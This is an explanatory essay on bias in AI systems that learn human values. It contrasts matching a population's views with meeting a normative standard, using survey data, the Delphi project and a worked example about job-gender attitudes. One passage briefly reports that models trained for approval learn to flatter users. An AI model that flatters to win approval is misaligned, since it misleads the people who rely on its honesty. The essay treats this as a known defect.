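# What counts as bias in an AI that learns human values: departure from the population's views or from a normative standard

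## What a value learner is, and two things "bias" can mean for it

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from data such as surveys, ratings, moral judgments or comparisons between answers, and then acts or answers accordingly. The most familiar examples are chatbots that developers train on records of people's preferences. Critics often call such systems biased, but they use the word for two different faults. A learner can misreport what people think, or it can report their views accurately and so repeat one that an ideal of fairness rejects. Engineers call correcting either fault debiasing, although the two corrections can push the system in opposite directions on a single question.

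*New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares, warns that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, and that a formal specification may fit their intentions poorly. This worry originally motivated the proposal to have the machine learn what to value, for example from labelled training data. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitating people can at best match what people already do. The more ambitious project is to learn a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that captures what humans care about, so that a system could do better by people than they do by themselves. Both approaches require someone to say what the values are, but according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment researchers rarely do so. They mostly recast the job as encoding people's demonstrated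 preferences in a reward function. This makes bias hard to assess, because measuring a learner's error requires a description of the values it should learn.

### From human data to answers

The simplest way to build a value learner is to start from a survey. If 300 of 1,000 adults agree with a statement and the rest disagree, a developer can use 30% agree and 70% disagree as the target distribution, the share of each answer that training aims to produce. When asked the same question many times in fresh conversations, the trained learner should agree about 30% of the time. A developer can also start from moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a neural network that learned from people's verdicts on right and wrong. Its makers describe it as a snapshot of its training data.

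Chatbots take a longer route. A language model assigns probabilities to text: given the words so far, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains. A base model is a language model that has had only this training in prediction. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant, the post-trained model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method around which today's post-training grew. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, sets it out in three steps:

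1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people preferred, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
3. They sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

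Training uses comparisons because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's outputs. In Lambert's account, preference data serve as a proxy for what people want.

Raters' choices between replies are a looser proxy for a population's views than survey answers, because raters pick the reply they prefer rather than state what they believe. Suppose a rater comparing two replies to a question about hiring rejects the one that favours male applicants. The rater may object to the view, or may agree with it and find the reply rude. So even if the raters were a perfect sample of the country, a model trained on their choices could drift away from the country's opinions. Raters are also seldom the only influence on a model. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a constitution, a written description of the values and behaviour the company wants. An assistant trained this way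 learns from both evidence of what people prefer and its developer's statement of how it ought to behave, and no single answer shows which had more influence on it.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older sense, "deviation from a standard", which is more neutral than the accusation it carries in ordinary English. An estimate is statistically biased when it departs from the true value in the population, and a judgment is morally biased when it departs from a moral norm. Legal, social and psychological biases can be defined in the same way. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

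Danks and London imagine a company that trains a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but the same car is biased relative to driving in the whole United States, where the company means to sell it, because it has picked up local customs. They also consider an algorithm for allocating healthcare. Its decisions will affect the future health of the population, and the present pattern may be unjust, so its designers might deliberately train it on data that show the desired pattern instead of the actual one. This would introduce a statistical bias in order to remove a moral one. Danks and London conclude that a bare accusation of bias is "uninformative" unless the accuser also says which norm the algorithm departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable all things considered.

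Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, give the example of a university that uses records of past students to predict which new ones will succeed. The predictions are statistically biased if they depart systematically from those records, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on, say, a student's gender. A prediction can be biased in one sense but not the other, and the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Fazelpour and Danks add that people with different values can often support the same policy in politics, but in machine learning different values almost always imply different objective functions (the quantity that training maximises or minimises), and so different algorithms, an issue that builders of value learners will encounter early.

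For a value learner, two standards do most of the work:

- **Population standard.** The learner is unbiased when its answers match the views that a stated group of people actually hold. That group is the reference population, and it might be a country's adults, the product's users or the paid raters.
- **Normative standard.** The learner is unbiased when its answers match what a stated ideal, such as equal treatment, says they should be.

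The literature has no settled usage of "bias". *AMBEDKAR* (2025) defines bias in language models as systematic deviation from "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses", which is a normative standard. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls a dataset biased when its mix of protected attributes, such as gender, diverges from that of a reference population. This is a population standard, but it applies to attributes rather than opinions. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, propose using "bias" for the neutral fact of a deviation and "fairness" for the moral judgment of it. Their rule is sensible, but few people outside their field follow it.

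In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and the argument that followed showed how loose use of the word "bias" can cause confusion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes the resulting quarrel between LeCun and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as people talking past one another. The words "algorithm" and "bias" were both sources of confusion. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, notes that participants held very different implicit understandings of bias. LeCun was describing a mismatch between a dataset and the people the tool would be used on, while many of his critics were objecting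 to social inequality, which a better sample would not remove.

### Statistical bias and societal bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the world according to the data, the world as it is, and the world "as it should and could be". Statistical bias is the gap between the data and the world as it is, and it comes from unrepresentative samples and measurement errors. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be.

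In their lending example, a bank's complete and accurate record of its applicants' incomes would have no statistical bias. But if employers systematically pay women less, the record would contain a societal bias, and a lending model built on it could help perpetuate the difference. The two kinds of bias can also reinforce each other. Heavier policing of a minority is a societal bias, and it produces a statistical bias when someone uses arrests to measure crime. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, record a related term, historical bias, for unwanted patterns that remain even after perfect measurement and sampling. Collecting more or better data can therefore correct only statistical bias.

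Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, restate the distinction as a choice between measuring a model against the real world and measuring it against an ideal one. If a model predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries, and the statistics agree, it is unbiased relative to the real world but biased relative to an ideal of equality. They observe that most research on bias in machine learning uses the ideal, but they choose the real world for their own subject, the conduct of states in the UN Security Council. In one of their tests, a language model votes on 66 failed draft resolutions as the representative of a permanent member, and they compare its votes with the recorded ones. If Britain voted against a draft and the model votes for it as Britain, Britain's score moves one point towards support.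 Under this method, each country's unbiased position is its own voting record, whereas an ideal of equal treatment would set one position for all five permanent members.

Unlike statistical bias, societal bias depends on a definition of the world as it should and could be. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, point out that Mitchell and colleagues never give this definition, and that nobody can without a philosophical theory. Such theories disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust if the people affected are not responsible for it. John Rawls accepted inequalities that arise from unequal natural gifts, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A luck egalitarian could therefore find societal bias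 in a record of incomes that reflects differences in inborn talent, while a Rawlsian could find none. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the actual world can depart from an ideal in several respects and for many causes, so even people who agree on an ideal need guidance on which departures matter in a given context.

This objection is sound but limited, because the theories agree on many real cases. Hertweck and colleagues themselves say that present American society is very unjust under both of these theories. The objection does show that calling a model "societally biased" is inadequate without saying which ideal is meant, so the normative standard as defined above requires a stated ideal. The population standard also requires choosing a reference population, but once somebody has chosen one, the rest is measurement.

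### Facts about a population and its views

A value learner deals mainly with what people think ought to be the case, rather than with facts about them such as wages, arrests and years of schooling. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "the real distribution".

Danks and London mention that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the American labour statistics of the time. We can't infer from either number who should hold those jobs. A country in which nearly every speech pathologist is a woman might agree almost unanimously that men should be equally welcome in the profession. If a language model writes stories about speech pathologists and makes 97% of them women, it has matched a fact about employment without learning a value. A developer who defends those stories as faithful to "what society believes" is confusing who holds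 the jobs with what people believe about who should.

The same slip can happen in the course of debiasing. Hellström and colleagues describe a measure for labelled data that counts how often a label such as "cooking" occurs with "woman" and divides by its occurrences with "woman" and "man" together:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

where c is the number of joint occurrences. A result above one half counts as bias. The formula contains a standard, equal shares, which nobody has to state because the arithmetic assumes it. It is also a standard for how often things occur. A developer could bring the ratio down to exactly one half and still have a model that, when somebody asks who ought to do the cooking, answers "women".

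When the scheme of Mitchell and colleagues is applied to views instead of facts, the data are survey responses or preference records. The world as it is becomes what the reference population really thinks, and the world as it should be becomes the answer that the stated ideal requires. A population's views are also facts of a kind, since "30% of adults agree" is true or false, and a learner can report it without endorsing anything. The two standards conflict when the learner answers in its own voice. Neuman (2026) describes this conflict in *Justice After Identity*. A population's strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make the policy just, yet people might accuse a model that resists the prejudice of failing to represent human values.

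### A running example

In an example with invented numbers, 30% of a country's adults, the reference population, agree with the statement "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women". The normative standard is equal treatment of men and women, under which the learner should agree 0% of the time. When asked many times, the learner agrees in 10% of its answers.

This learner is biased by both standards. Its 10% agreement rate is 20 percentage points below the population's, so population debiasing raises it to 30%. The rate is also 10 points above the normative standard, so normative debiasing lowers it to 0%. Two engineers told to "remove the gender bias from this answer" could both do competent work and deliver models that differ by 30 points.

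Whether the learner counts as biased also depends on the reference population. Suppose the paid raters are more egalitarian than the country and only 10% of them agree with the statement. Relative to the raters, the learner is already exactly right.

Let *q* be the share of answers in which the learner agrees, *p* the population's share, and *n* the share that the norm allows. The learner's bias is *q* − *p* by the population standard and *q* − *n* by the normative one. The two biases differ by *p* − *n*, which is 30 points here. Training changes only *q*, so it cannot bring both biases to zero unless *p* equals *n*. When *q* is between 0% and 30%, moving it a point closer to one standard moves it a point further from the other.

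If the learner instead starts at 45%, perhaps because its training text contained a lot of old writing, it agrees too often by both standards. Both corrections then lower that figure.

| Learner agrees in | Distance from the population's 30% | Distance from the norm's 0% | Population debiasing | Normative debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of answers | 15 points | 45 points | lowers it | lowers it |
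| 30% | 0 points | 30 points | stops | lowers it |
| 20% | 10 points | 20 points | raises it | lowers it |
| 10% | 20 points | 10 points | raises it | lowers it |
| 0% | 30 points | 0 points | raises it | stops |

From 45% down to 30%, the engineers have no reason to disagree and may never discover that they are aiming at different numbers. Many real projects probably begin in this range, with a model cruder than both the public and the ideal, which would help explain why the confusion so often goes unnoticed.

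A before-and-after comparison can hide the disagreement between the two standards for even longer. Suppose the team continues past 30% and stops at 20%. The distance from the population has fallen from 15 points to 10 and the distance from the norm from 45 to 20, so the team can truthfully report less bias by both standards, even though training from 30% to 20% made the learner less accurate about what the population thinks. The distance from the population exceeds its starting value only below 15%.

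## Choosing the standard: the case for matching the population and the case for departing from it

Once the learner in the running example has fallen to 30% agreement, its developers have to pick a standard. If they stop there, the model will keep telling some users that men have a better claim than women to a scarce job, but lowering agreement to 0% would overrule the three in ten adults who hold that view. Both choices have serious defenders, and some researchers would rather let the public decide.

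### The case for matching the population

A company that trains its model down to 0% has settled a contested public question for everyone who uses the product, though nobody elected its developers and most users will never know they made a decision. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* defends building Delphi from ordinary people's judgments partly on these grounds, arguing that society has not agreed on the general principles of morality and that scientists alone should not pick them for everyone. A later paper on the same system, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes the more modest claim that a large collection of many people's judgments reduces how much researchers must rely on their own, though some reliance always remains.

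Neuman gives developers another reason for humility. A model that always supports rights, tolerance and inclusion may reflect the professional norms of educational and technological institutions. Those norms may be defensible, but a developer who calls the result "unbiased" is treating the morality of one time and place as the neutral baseline for judging all others. A developer who trains to 0% can be right about equal treatment but wrong to call the model neutral.

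A developer who accepts all this might train the model to give whichever answer most adults give. In the running example, 70% disagree with the statement, so the model would disagree every time and never give the answer of the other 30%. Where 60% of a population shares a prejudice, the same rule would make the model express it in every answer. The rule looks harmless, even welcome, in the running example because the majority there happens to favour equal treatment.

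The alternative is distributional pluralism, one of three ways for a model to handle disagreement that Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe and Kazeev and Phan (2026) summarise in *Position*. Under Overton pluralism, the model lays out the range of reasonable answers; under steerable pluralism, it takes on a particular perspective on request; and under distributional pluralism, its answers have the same spread as the population's. Distributional pluralism applies the population standard to the whole range of opinion, so it represents minority opinions in proportion to their size, but it does not protect the minorities themselves. If 1% of a country belongs to an ethnic group that most of the others dislike, a faithful learner gives the group's own view of itself about 1% of the time and reproduces the dislike in full.

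Even people who find the population's views repugnant should accept that a model has to match them when its use depends on accuracy. Anyone who uses a model to forecast a referendum, or to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents, needs to know how many people really hold each view. A pollster who deleted the sexist answers from a survey would be falsifying the results, and so would a developer who trained those answers out of a model meant to stand in for a survey.

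### The case for departing from it

Kazeev and Phan think matching preferences is the wrong target because people's preferences, even coherent and widely shared ones, often produce societies that those same people would rather not live in. They propose a minimum standard that no preference may override. The model's objective is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may do so.

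If honesty were one term in the objective, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and a model might learn to exaggerate a drug's effects so that patients keep taking it. As a constraint, honesty rules out the exaggeration however much good it would do. When no answer satisfies all the constraints, the model refuses.

Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt to the user in language, formality, dietary defaults and advice on trade-offs where neither side is simply correct, such as growth against conservation. They reject a model that treats bribery as fine where it is normal, or that uses distributional pluralism to reproduce the exact frequency of misogyny in a population. So they reject the job question's 30% target outright.

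The best evidence for departing from the population's views is the gap between what people want from an AI and what they reward in it. Users say they value honesty, yet people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and models trained for approval learn to flatter. A developer who overrides the ratings in this case is putting people's considered wishes ahead of their immediate reactions, which is hard to call contempt for the public. AI companies already treat such flattery as a defect.

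The evidence that majorities hold values below the floor is more mixed, because some of the figures measure practices rather than views and so exaggerate the conflict. Kazeev and Phan cite the World Values Survey, in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt reported that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Someone who resents the practice would give the same answer. They also cite estimates that about 80% of the world's young children experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary. A learner that inferred adults' views from the first figure would greatly overstate support for physical punishment. Other figures do measure views, and they show a real conflict. Fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never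 justifiable, and majorities in much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality.

The floor also has a gap for the learner in the running example. The opinion that men have more right to a scarce job is not a factual error or a lie. Competence might rule out advice that leads an employer to reject the best applicant, but not the opinion itself. Lawfulness, as Kazeev and Phan define it, means that officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, whatever the rules contain, so a statute reserving jobs for men could meet this standard. They also list gender roles among the values that have no external benchmark. By their own test, the job question seems to fall among the trade-offs on which a model should adapt to its users, which they clearly don't want. To exclude the opinion, they would have to add equal treatment to the floor and defend it as a moral commitment.

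Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) also reject preference matching, but they would use a procedure to set the norm. Their position is contractualist, meaning that rules get their authority from the agreement of the people who live under them. As Kazeev and Phan describe the proposal, all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate the normative standards that an AI follows. This partly answers the complaint that developers lack a mandate. It could also give women looking for work a say because they are the ones harmed, whereas a survey gives each of them no more weight than a retired man with nothing at stake.

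Kazeev and Phan object that parties who hold values below the floor may write those values into the agreement. The objection is strong if powerful parties can outvote the rest, and weaker if the people those values would harm can block the agreement. But if anyone can block it, the parties may never agree, and the developer would still have no standard. Contractualism therefore needs some rules set outside the negotiation, at least about who takes part and who can block what.

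### Measuring first and leaving the rest to the public

Some researchers would separate measurement from the decision about which standard to follow. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* suggests that researchers can draw different pictures of what people's moralities share by changing whose judgments a learner is given, from one country's to the whole world's. It treats the choice between universal standards and local beliefs in applications as a matter for "collective social decisions". In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) similarly wants evaluation that "reveals rather than prescribes". Her World Values Benchmark uses World Values Survey data to assess the spread of a model's answers instead of marking single answers right or wrong.

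Measuring the gap between the model and the public first is sound advice for an evaluator, because people can hardly argue well about whether a model should move until they know that the public stands at 30% and the model at 10%. The advice helps the developer less. A product on sale answers the job question while the public deliberates, if it ever does, and that answer works as a policy until someone changes it. The developer therefore still needs to choose one of the two standards sooner or later.

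### The Delphi dispute

Delphi is a prominent attempt to build a value learner that only describes people's moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues compiled 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, many of them taken from online forums and an advice column, and trained a language model to predict them. For "helping a friend", Delphi returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news", it returns "it's bad". On situations kept out of training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the day, when given no examples. Jiang and colleagues describe the annotators as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, which is a narrow reference population.

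Delphi's makers also moved partway towards a normative standard. They took about 28,000 of their examples, less than 2% of the total, from a collection of social-media posts that annotators had checked for offensiveness and stereotypes. The makers rewrote each post as the act of saying it, so that Delphi would learn to condemn, for example, "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women". The annotators had judged only whether a post was offensive or lewd, and the makers converted "offensive" to "bad".

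The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021 and at first billed it as a "moral machine", according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Visitors soon got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project. They argue that a machine that issues moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment prescribes how people ought to act. They add that nobody is accountable for the machine's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw her own judgment, but she has no control over the new ones that Delphi produces from hers and thousands of others. They call the result "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority while giving nobody a chance to take part or argue back.

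Delphi's makers answered in a revision of their paper. They point out that philosophers use "normative" for claims about what people should do, while social scientists also use it for what most people in fact do. They say Delphi is normative only in the social scientists' sense, and compare it to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Getting from "most people judge this wrong" to "everyone should avoid this" takes a further argument, which the makers say they do not offer. They also say they do not support using Delphi to make real decisions.

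The comparison with a survey is apt and counts against Delphi. A survey reports that a certain share of adults in a certain country agree, so a reader can see who answered and how many dissented. Delphi returned only "it's rude", with no population or share. Talat and colleagues observe that this kind of training can at best produce probabilities that match a poll of the people behind the data, so a well-trained model could have supplied estimated shares. Delphi's makers chose an output that hid them. Even as a description of people's views, then, a single verdict fails the population standard whenever people disagree.

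Talat and colleagues therefore have the better argument about Delphi as its makers built it, but their case does not extend to every learner trained on moral judgments. They partly concede this in the published version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), where they allow that such a corpus might help to measure a population's ethical views if researchers justified the method against surveys and other established methods. A learner that returns "30% of adults agree" would be measuring those views. The form of a system's answers makes it normative in practice, even if a disclaimer appears elsewhere on the page.

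A descriptive project can quickly come to rely on a norm, as Delphi did when its makers tested it for unequal treatment. They took 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and paired each with 213 social identities, which gave about 8,000 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". They counted every failure by Delphi to agree as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall. The rate was 6.07% for identities defined by socio-economic status, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

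This test would make little sense if the aim were purely to describe, because an accurate model of a prejudiced population should fail it. Delphi's makers admit that they used a prescriptive standard here. The test's wording also mixes facts with ideals. "Poor people have the right to own property" can mean that they do have it or that they ought to. When the makers changed "have" to "should have", the failures fell from 1.3% to 0.19%, so some of the original failures may have reflected Delphi's estimate of how the world treats poor people.

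To reduce the failures, the makers selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the website, most of them about gender, race or other identities. They showed annotators Delphi's answers and asked them to correct the wrong ones. The retrained model, Delphi+, failed on 0.68% of the original statements and was about as accurate as before on the crowd's other judgments. The corrections came from the crowd, so better data about the population also moved the model towards the norm, as in the running example, where both engineers want to bring a learner down from 45%. But annotators from a population that rejects some of those rights could have increased the failures.

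### Two arguments with a missing premise

People on both sides of the dispute tend to make an inference that does not follow. One such inference is that a model should say something because most people think it. This fails most obviously on questions of fact. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and presumably nobody wants a model to repeat that mistake.

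On moral questions, the step requires a further premise, such as that majority opinion is good evidence of what is right. Delphi's makers sketch an argument for this premise without endorsing it: if many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often close to the truth, and if there are moral truths, averaging moral judgments might work the same way. Talat and colleagues discuss a real contest like this, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which the average guess at an ox's weight was very close to the actual weight. They call the extension to morality a category error because moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check.

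One can reject the extension without going that far. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors cancel. But a shared prejudice pushes everyone's judgment the same way. Talat and colleagues give the example of anti-Roma views, which most people in some parts of Europe hold. Asking ten times as many people there would only measure the prejudice more precisely. So even someone who believes in moral truth should distrust the average on a question like this, where the population and the norm are likely to be far apart. If the user asked what most people think, however, the model should report the majority view.

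The opposite mistake is to conclude that because the majority can be wrong, the developer may correct it. Majorities have been wrong, and Talat and colleagues mention the justification of slavery in the United States. They also quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what one age universally believes can strike a later one as absurd. But developers live in the same age as everyone else, so their convictions can be wrong too. Kazeev and Phan distinguish the legitimacy of the process that produces a norm from the quality of the norm to show that a popular norm may be bad. The same distinction implies that a developer may lack the authority to impose a good norm. Kazeev and Phan partly accept this, since they want developers to publish the floor in numbered versions, with reasons, and to let affected communities challenge it.

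They are right, though, that developers have no neutral option. In practice, they observe, a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows the preferences of whichever raters the annotation budget happened to cover. If those raters are more egalitarian than the country, a developer who leaves the ratings alone has already departed from the country's views without telling anyone, whereas people could at least argue with an open departure.

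How much authority a developer needs depends on the kind of correction it makes. A company hardly needs a public mandate to stop its model from asserting that men have more right to jobs, because it is controlling what its own product says, much as a newspaper controls its editorials. Having the model argue for equal treatment with everyone who raises the subject is a bigger step, which calls for a published norm and some way to object. Majorities can be wrong, but that never justifies a model telling a user that no adults agree with the statement when 30% do. Doing so would break two of Kazeev and Phan's own constraints, accuracy and honesty.

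### Choosing by use

Much of the disagreement goes away once the developer specifies what the learner's answers are for. A learner can predict what people think, speak for them, advise someone, or decide about someone, and choosing the wrong standard does different harm in each case. The examples that follow are hypothetical, and their harms are inferred, not measured.

Suppose a labour ministry is considering a campaign against prejudice in hiring and asks a model what share of adults think men have more right to scarce jobs. The population standard is the right one here because the task is to predict what people think. A model trained to favour equal treatment would answer 0%, and the ministry would drop the campaign because it would conclude that it had nobody to persuade. The correction was meant to protect women, but it would harm them by leaving them to face the same prejudice at interviews.

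A trade union branch asks a model to draft its reply to an employer who wants to introduce weekend shifts. Of the members, 60% oppose the plan and 40% want the extra pay. Speaking for people also calls for the population standard, but the relevant population here is the branch's members, not the country's adults. A model trained on the norm that weekends belong to family life would write as if every member opposed the plan, and the 40% could lose the extra pay without the employer learning that they wanted it. Distributional pluralism also needs care here. A model that picked one position at random, with a 40% chance of welcoming the shifts, would match the members' views over many letters but misrepresent them in each one, so each letter has to report the split.

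The case for a normative standard is stronger when the learner gives advice. Suppose a manager who can afford only one new employee asks whether to prefer the male applicant. If the learner's advice matched the population's 30%, it would tell about three in ten such managers to prefer him. That would harm women who never see the conversation and cannot answer it. An adviser still needs accurate facts about the population. If a graduate in Beirut asks how to get a public-sector job, a useful answer includes the fact that connections often matter there, and a model can explain that without helping to arrange a bribe. The norm should also stay narrow. Kazeev and Phan call it incompetent to give career guidance that assumes individualist values to someone who doesn't hold them, and a developer who extended the norm to every such choice would give people bad advice about their own lives.

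The case for a normative standard is strongest when the system makes decisions rather than giving advice or measuring opinion. Imagine a letting agency that uses a learner to accept or reject tenants in a town where most residents hold anti-Roma views. A system that matched the population's views would reject Roma families, who are too few to change the average. A manager can ignore bad advice and a ministry can commission a second survey, but a rejected family has already lost the flat. A normative standard that nobody outside the company can read would be only a partial improvement. Talat and colleagues point out that European data-protection law lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights, and that a system like Delphi would leave them little room to do so. An applicant cannot rebut the average opinion of a crowd, but she can contest a decision if it rests on a written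 norm definite enough for her to show that the system broke it.

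## Measuring the population's values

A developer who trains by the population standard needs the population's rate of agreement as a target. The running example sets this rate at 30%. To measure it in a real country, the developer has to choose a reference population, sample it, weight the sample and word the question. The developer must also decide whether the learner should match an average, the full spread of answers, or the spread within each group.

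### Whose answers count

The statement in the running example is a real survey item, and agreement with it varies greatly between countries. The figures below come from the World Values Survey's American (2024), Egyptian (2023) and Malaysian files.

| Country and year | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | 4.7% | 15.9% | 79.2% |
| Malaysia, 2018 | 47.8% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
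| Egypt, 2018 | 89.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% |

Respondents in Malaysia and Egypt could also agree or disagree "strongly", and the table combines those answers with the plain ones. The figures are based on raw counts of respondents, which, according to the survey's catalogue, should not be read as estimates for a whole population, but no reasonable correction would close gaps this wide. A learner that agrees 30% of the time is about 25 points too high for the Americans and 59 points too low for the Egyptians, so population debiasing would lower its rate for the United States and raise it for Egypt.

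A developer with users in both countries might want a single target for both. Pooling the responses gives 31% agreement, because the survey happened to interview 2,596 Americans and only 1,200 Egyptians. Weighting the two countries equally gives 47%, almost the same as the Malaysian figure. Weighting every adult equally gives roughly 22%, because the United States has about four times as many adults as Egypt. All three are correct averages of the same answers, but none is close to the figure for either country.

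The choice also matters within a country. *Worldwide Optimism About Future of Gender Equality* (Horowitz and Fetterolf, 2020) reports a survey of 34 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 30 of them, people with less education were more likely to agree with the jobs statement. In 12, agreement was at least ten percentage points higher among people aged 50 and over than among those under 30. If a product's users are younger and better educated than the country as a whole, a target based on those users will show less agreement with the statement than one based on all adults.

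### Sampling and weighting

Once the developer has named the population, they need a sample of it. The rules of the World Values Survey call for probability samples, in which chance determines who takes part, with an effective size of 1,200 adults per country, or 1,000 in countries of under two million people. Effective size means the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. At 1,200, a measured share of 30% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. For a subgroup of 100 people, the margin is about 9 points, so a sample of this size will have too few respondents to set a precise separate target for a small group such as unemployed women over fifty.

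Some people are harder to survey than others, and analysts usually correct for this by weighting the responses. Suppose half of a country's adults left education after school, and 40% of these early leavers agree with the jobs statement, compared with 20% of other adults. Then 30% of all adults agree. If a survey of 1,000 people includes only 400 early leavers, it records 160 agreements from them and 120 from the others, or 28%. The analyst then counts each early leaver as 1.25 people (500 divided by 400) and everyone else as 0.83 (500 divided by 600), which brings the result back to 30%.

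The European Social Survey tells users of its data to always apply weights. Its main weight corrects for unequal chances of selection, for people who did not respond and for people whom the sampling missed. But weighting assumes that the people who responded hold similar views to the people in their group who did not. If people who left school early and refused the interview hold different views from those who left early and agreed to it, giving more weight to those who agreed won't recover the missing views.

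### The question and its options

Horowitz and Fetterolf report that 13% of Americans agreed with the jobs statement in 2019, nearly three times the World Values Survey's 4.7% two years earlier. Pew's results divide people into those who agreed and those who disagreed, but the World Values Survey also offered "neither agree nor disagree", which about one American in six chose. Some of them would probably have agreed if they had felt obliged to take a side, and the target is so small that this difference in format alone could double it. The middle option may not explain the whole gap, though, because the surveys also reached people in different ways and the World Values Survey figure is unweighted.

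The choice of question matters even more. Across the 34 countries, a median of 94% said it was important for women to have the same rights as men, while a median of 40% agreed that men should have more right to a scarce job. A developer who built the target from the first question would find almost no conflict between the population's views and equal treatment, but one who used the second would find a large conflict. The Pew Research Center (2010) found a similar contrast in Egypt, where 61% said women should be able to work outside the home and 75% said men should come first when jobs are short. Both questions are valid, but the target should come from the one closest to what users will ask.

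### Paid raters in place of the public

No survey covers most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers rely heavily on paid raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that whether raters need to resemble the public depends on why the developer consults them. If they merely extend the designers' judgment, one would expect them to resemble the designers. If they have some authority of their own, it is presumably as a "mini-legislature", a randomly chosen group that represents the whole community. Few preference datasets come from such a group, because annotation is expensive and companies rely on crowdworkers.

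Developers could in principle correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters by weighting their responses, as pollsters do with survey samples, but they would need to know who the raters are. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests training on groups of raters chosen by lot to mirror the population. It uses the PRISM dataset because PRISM links each preference to the rater's demographic details, which public preference datasets rarely include. Without those details, developers can't calculate weights or measure how much the pool differs from the population.

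A representative pool of raters can still give poor measurements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled opinion, because people will answer a question they have never considered and let its context shape their answer. In the two datasets they examined, the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their ratings would not cancel out as random carelessness mostly would. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and, for 18.6% of prompts, reversed the majority's judgment of whether a conversation was harmful.

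Removing inconsistent raters improves the measurement of each remaining opinion, but it also changes whose opinions the data contain if inconsistency is more common in some groups. A cautious developer would filter first and then weight the remaining raters to match the population, which requires demographic details.

### Comparing the learner's answers with the target

Averages are the easiest statistic to match but can be badly misleading. On a five-point scale from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"), a country where everybody answers "neither" has an average of 3, and so does a country split evenly between the two extremes. A learner trained on the average could describe the second country as if it were the first. Matching the full distribution avoids this, but it requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

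The usual choice is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as piles of earth, one for each answer. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. For K ordered answers, the normalised version is

nEMD = (sum of |Pₖ − Qₖ| for k = 1 to K − 1) / (K − 1)

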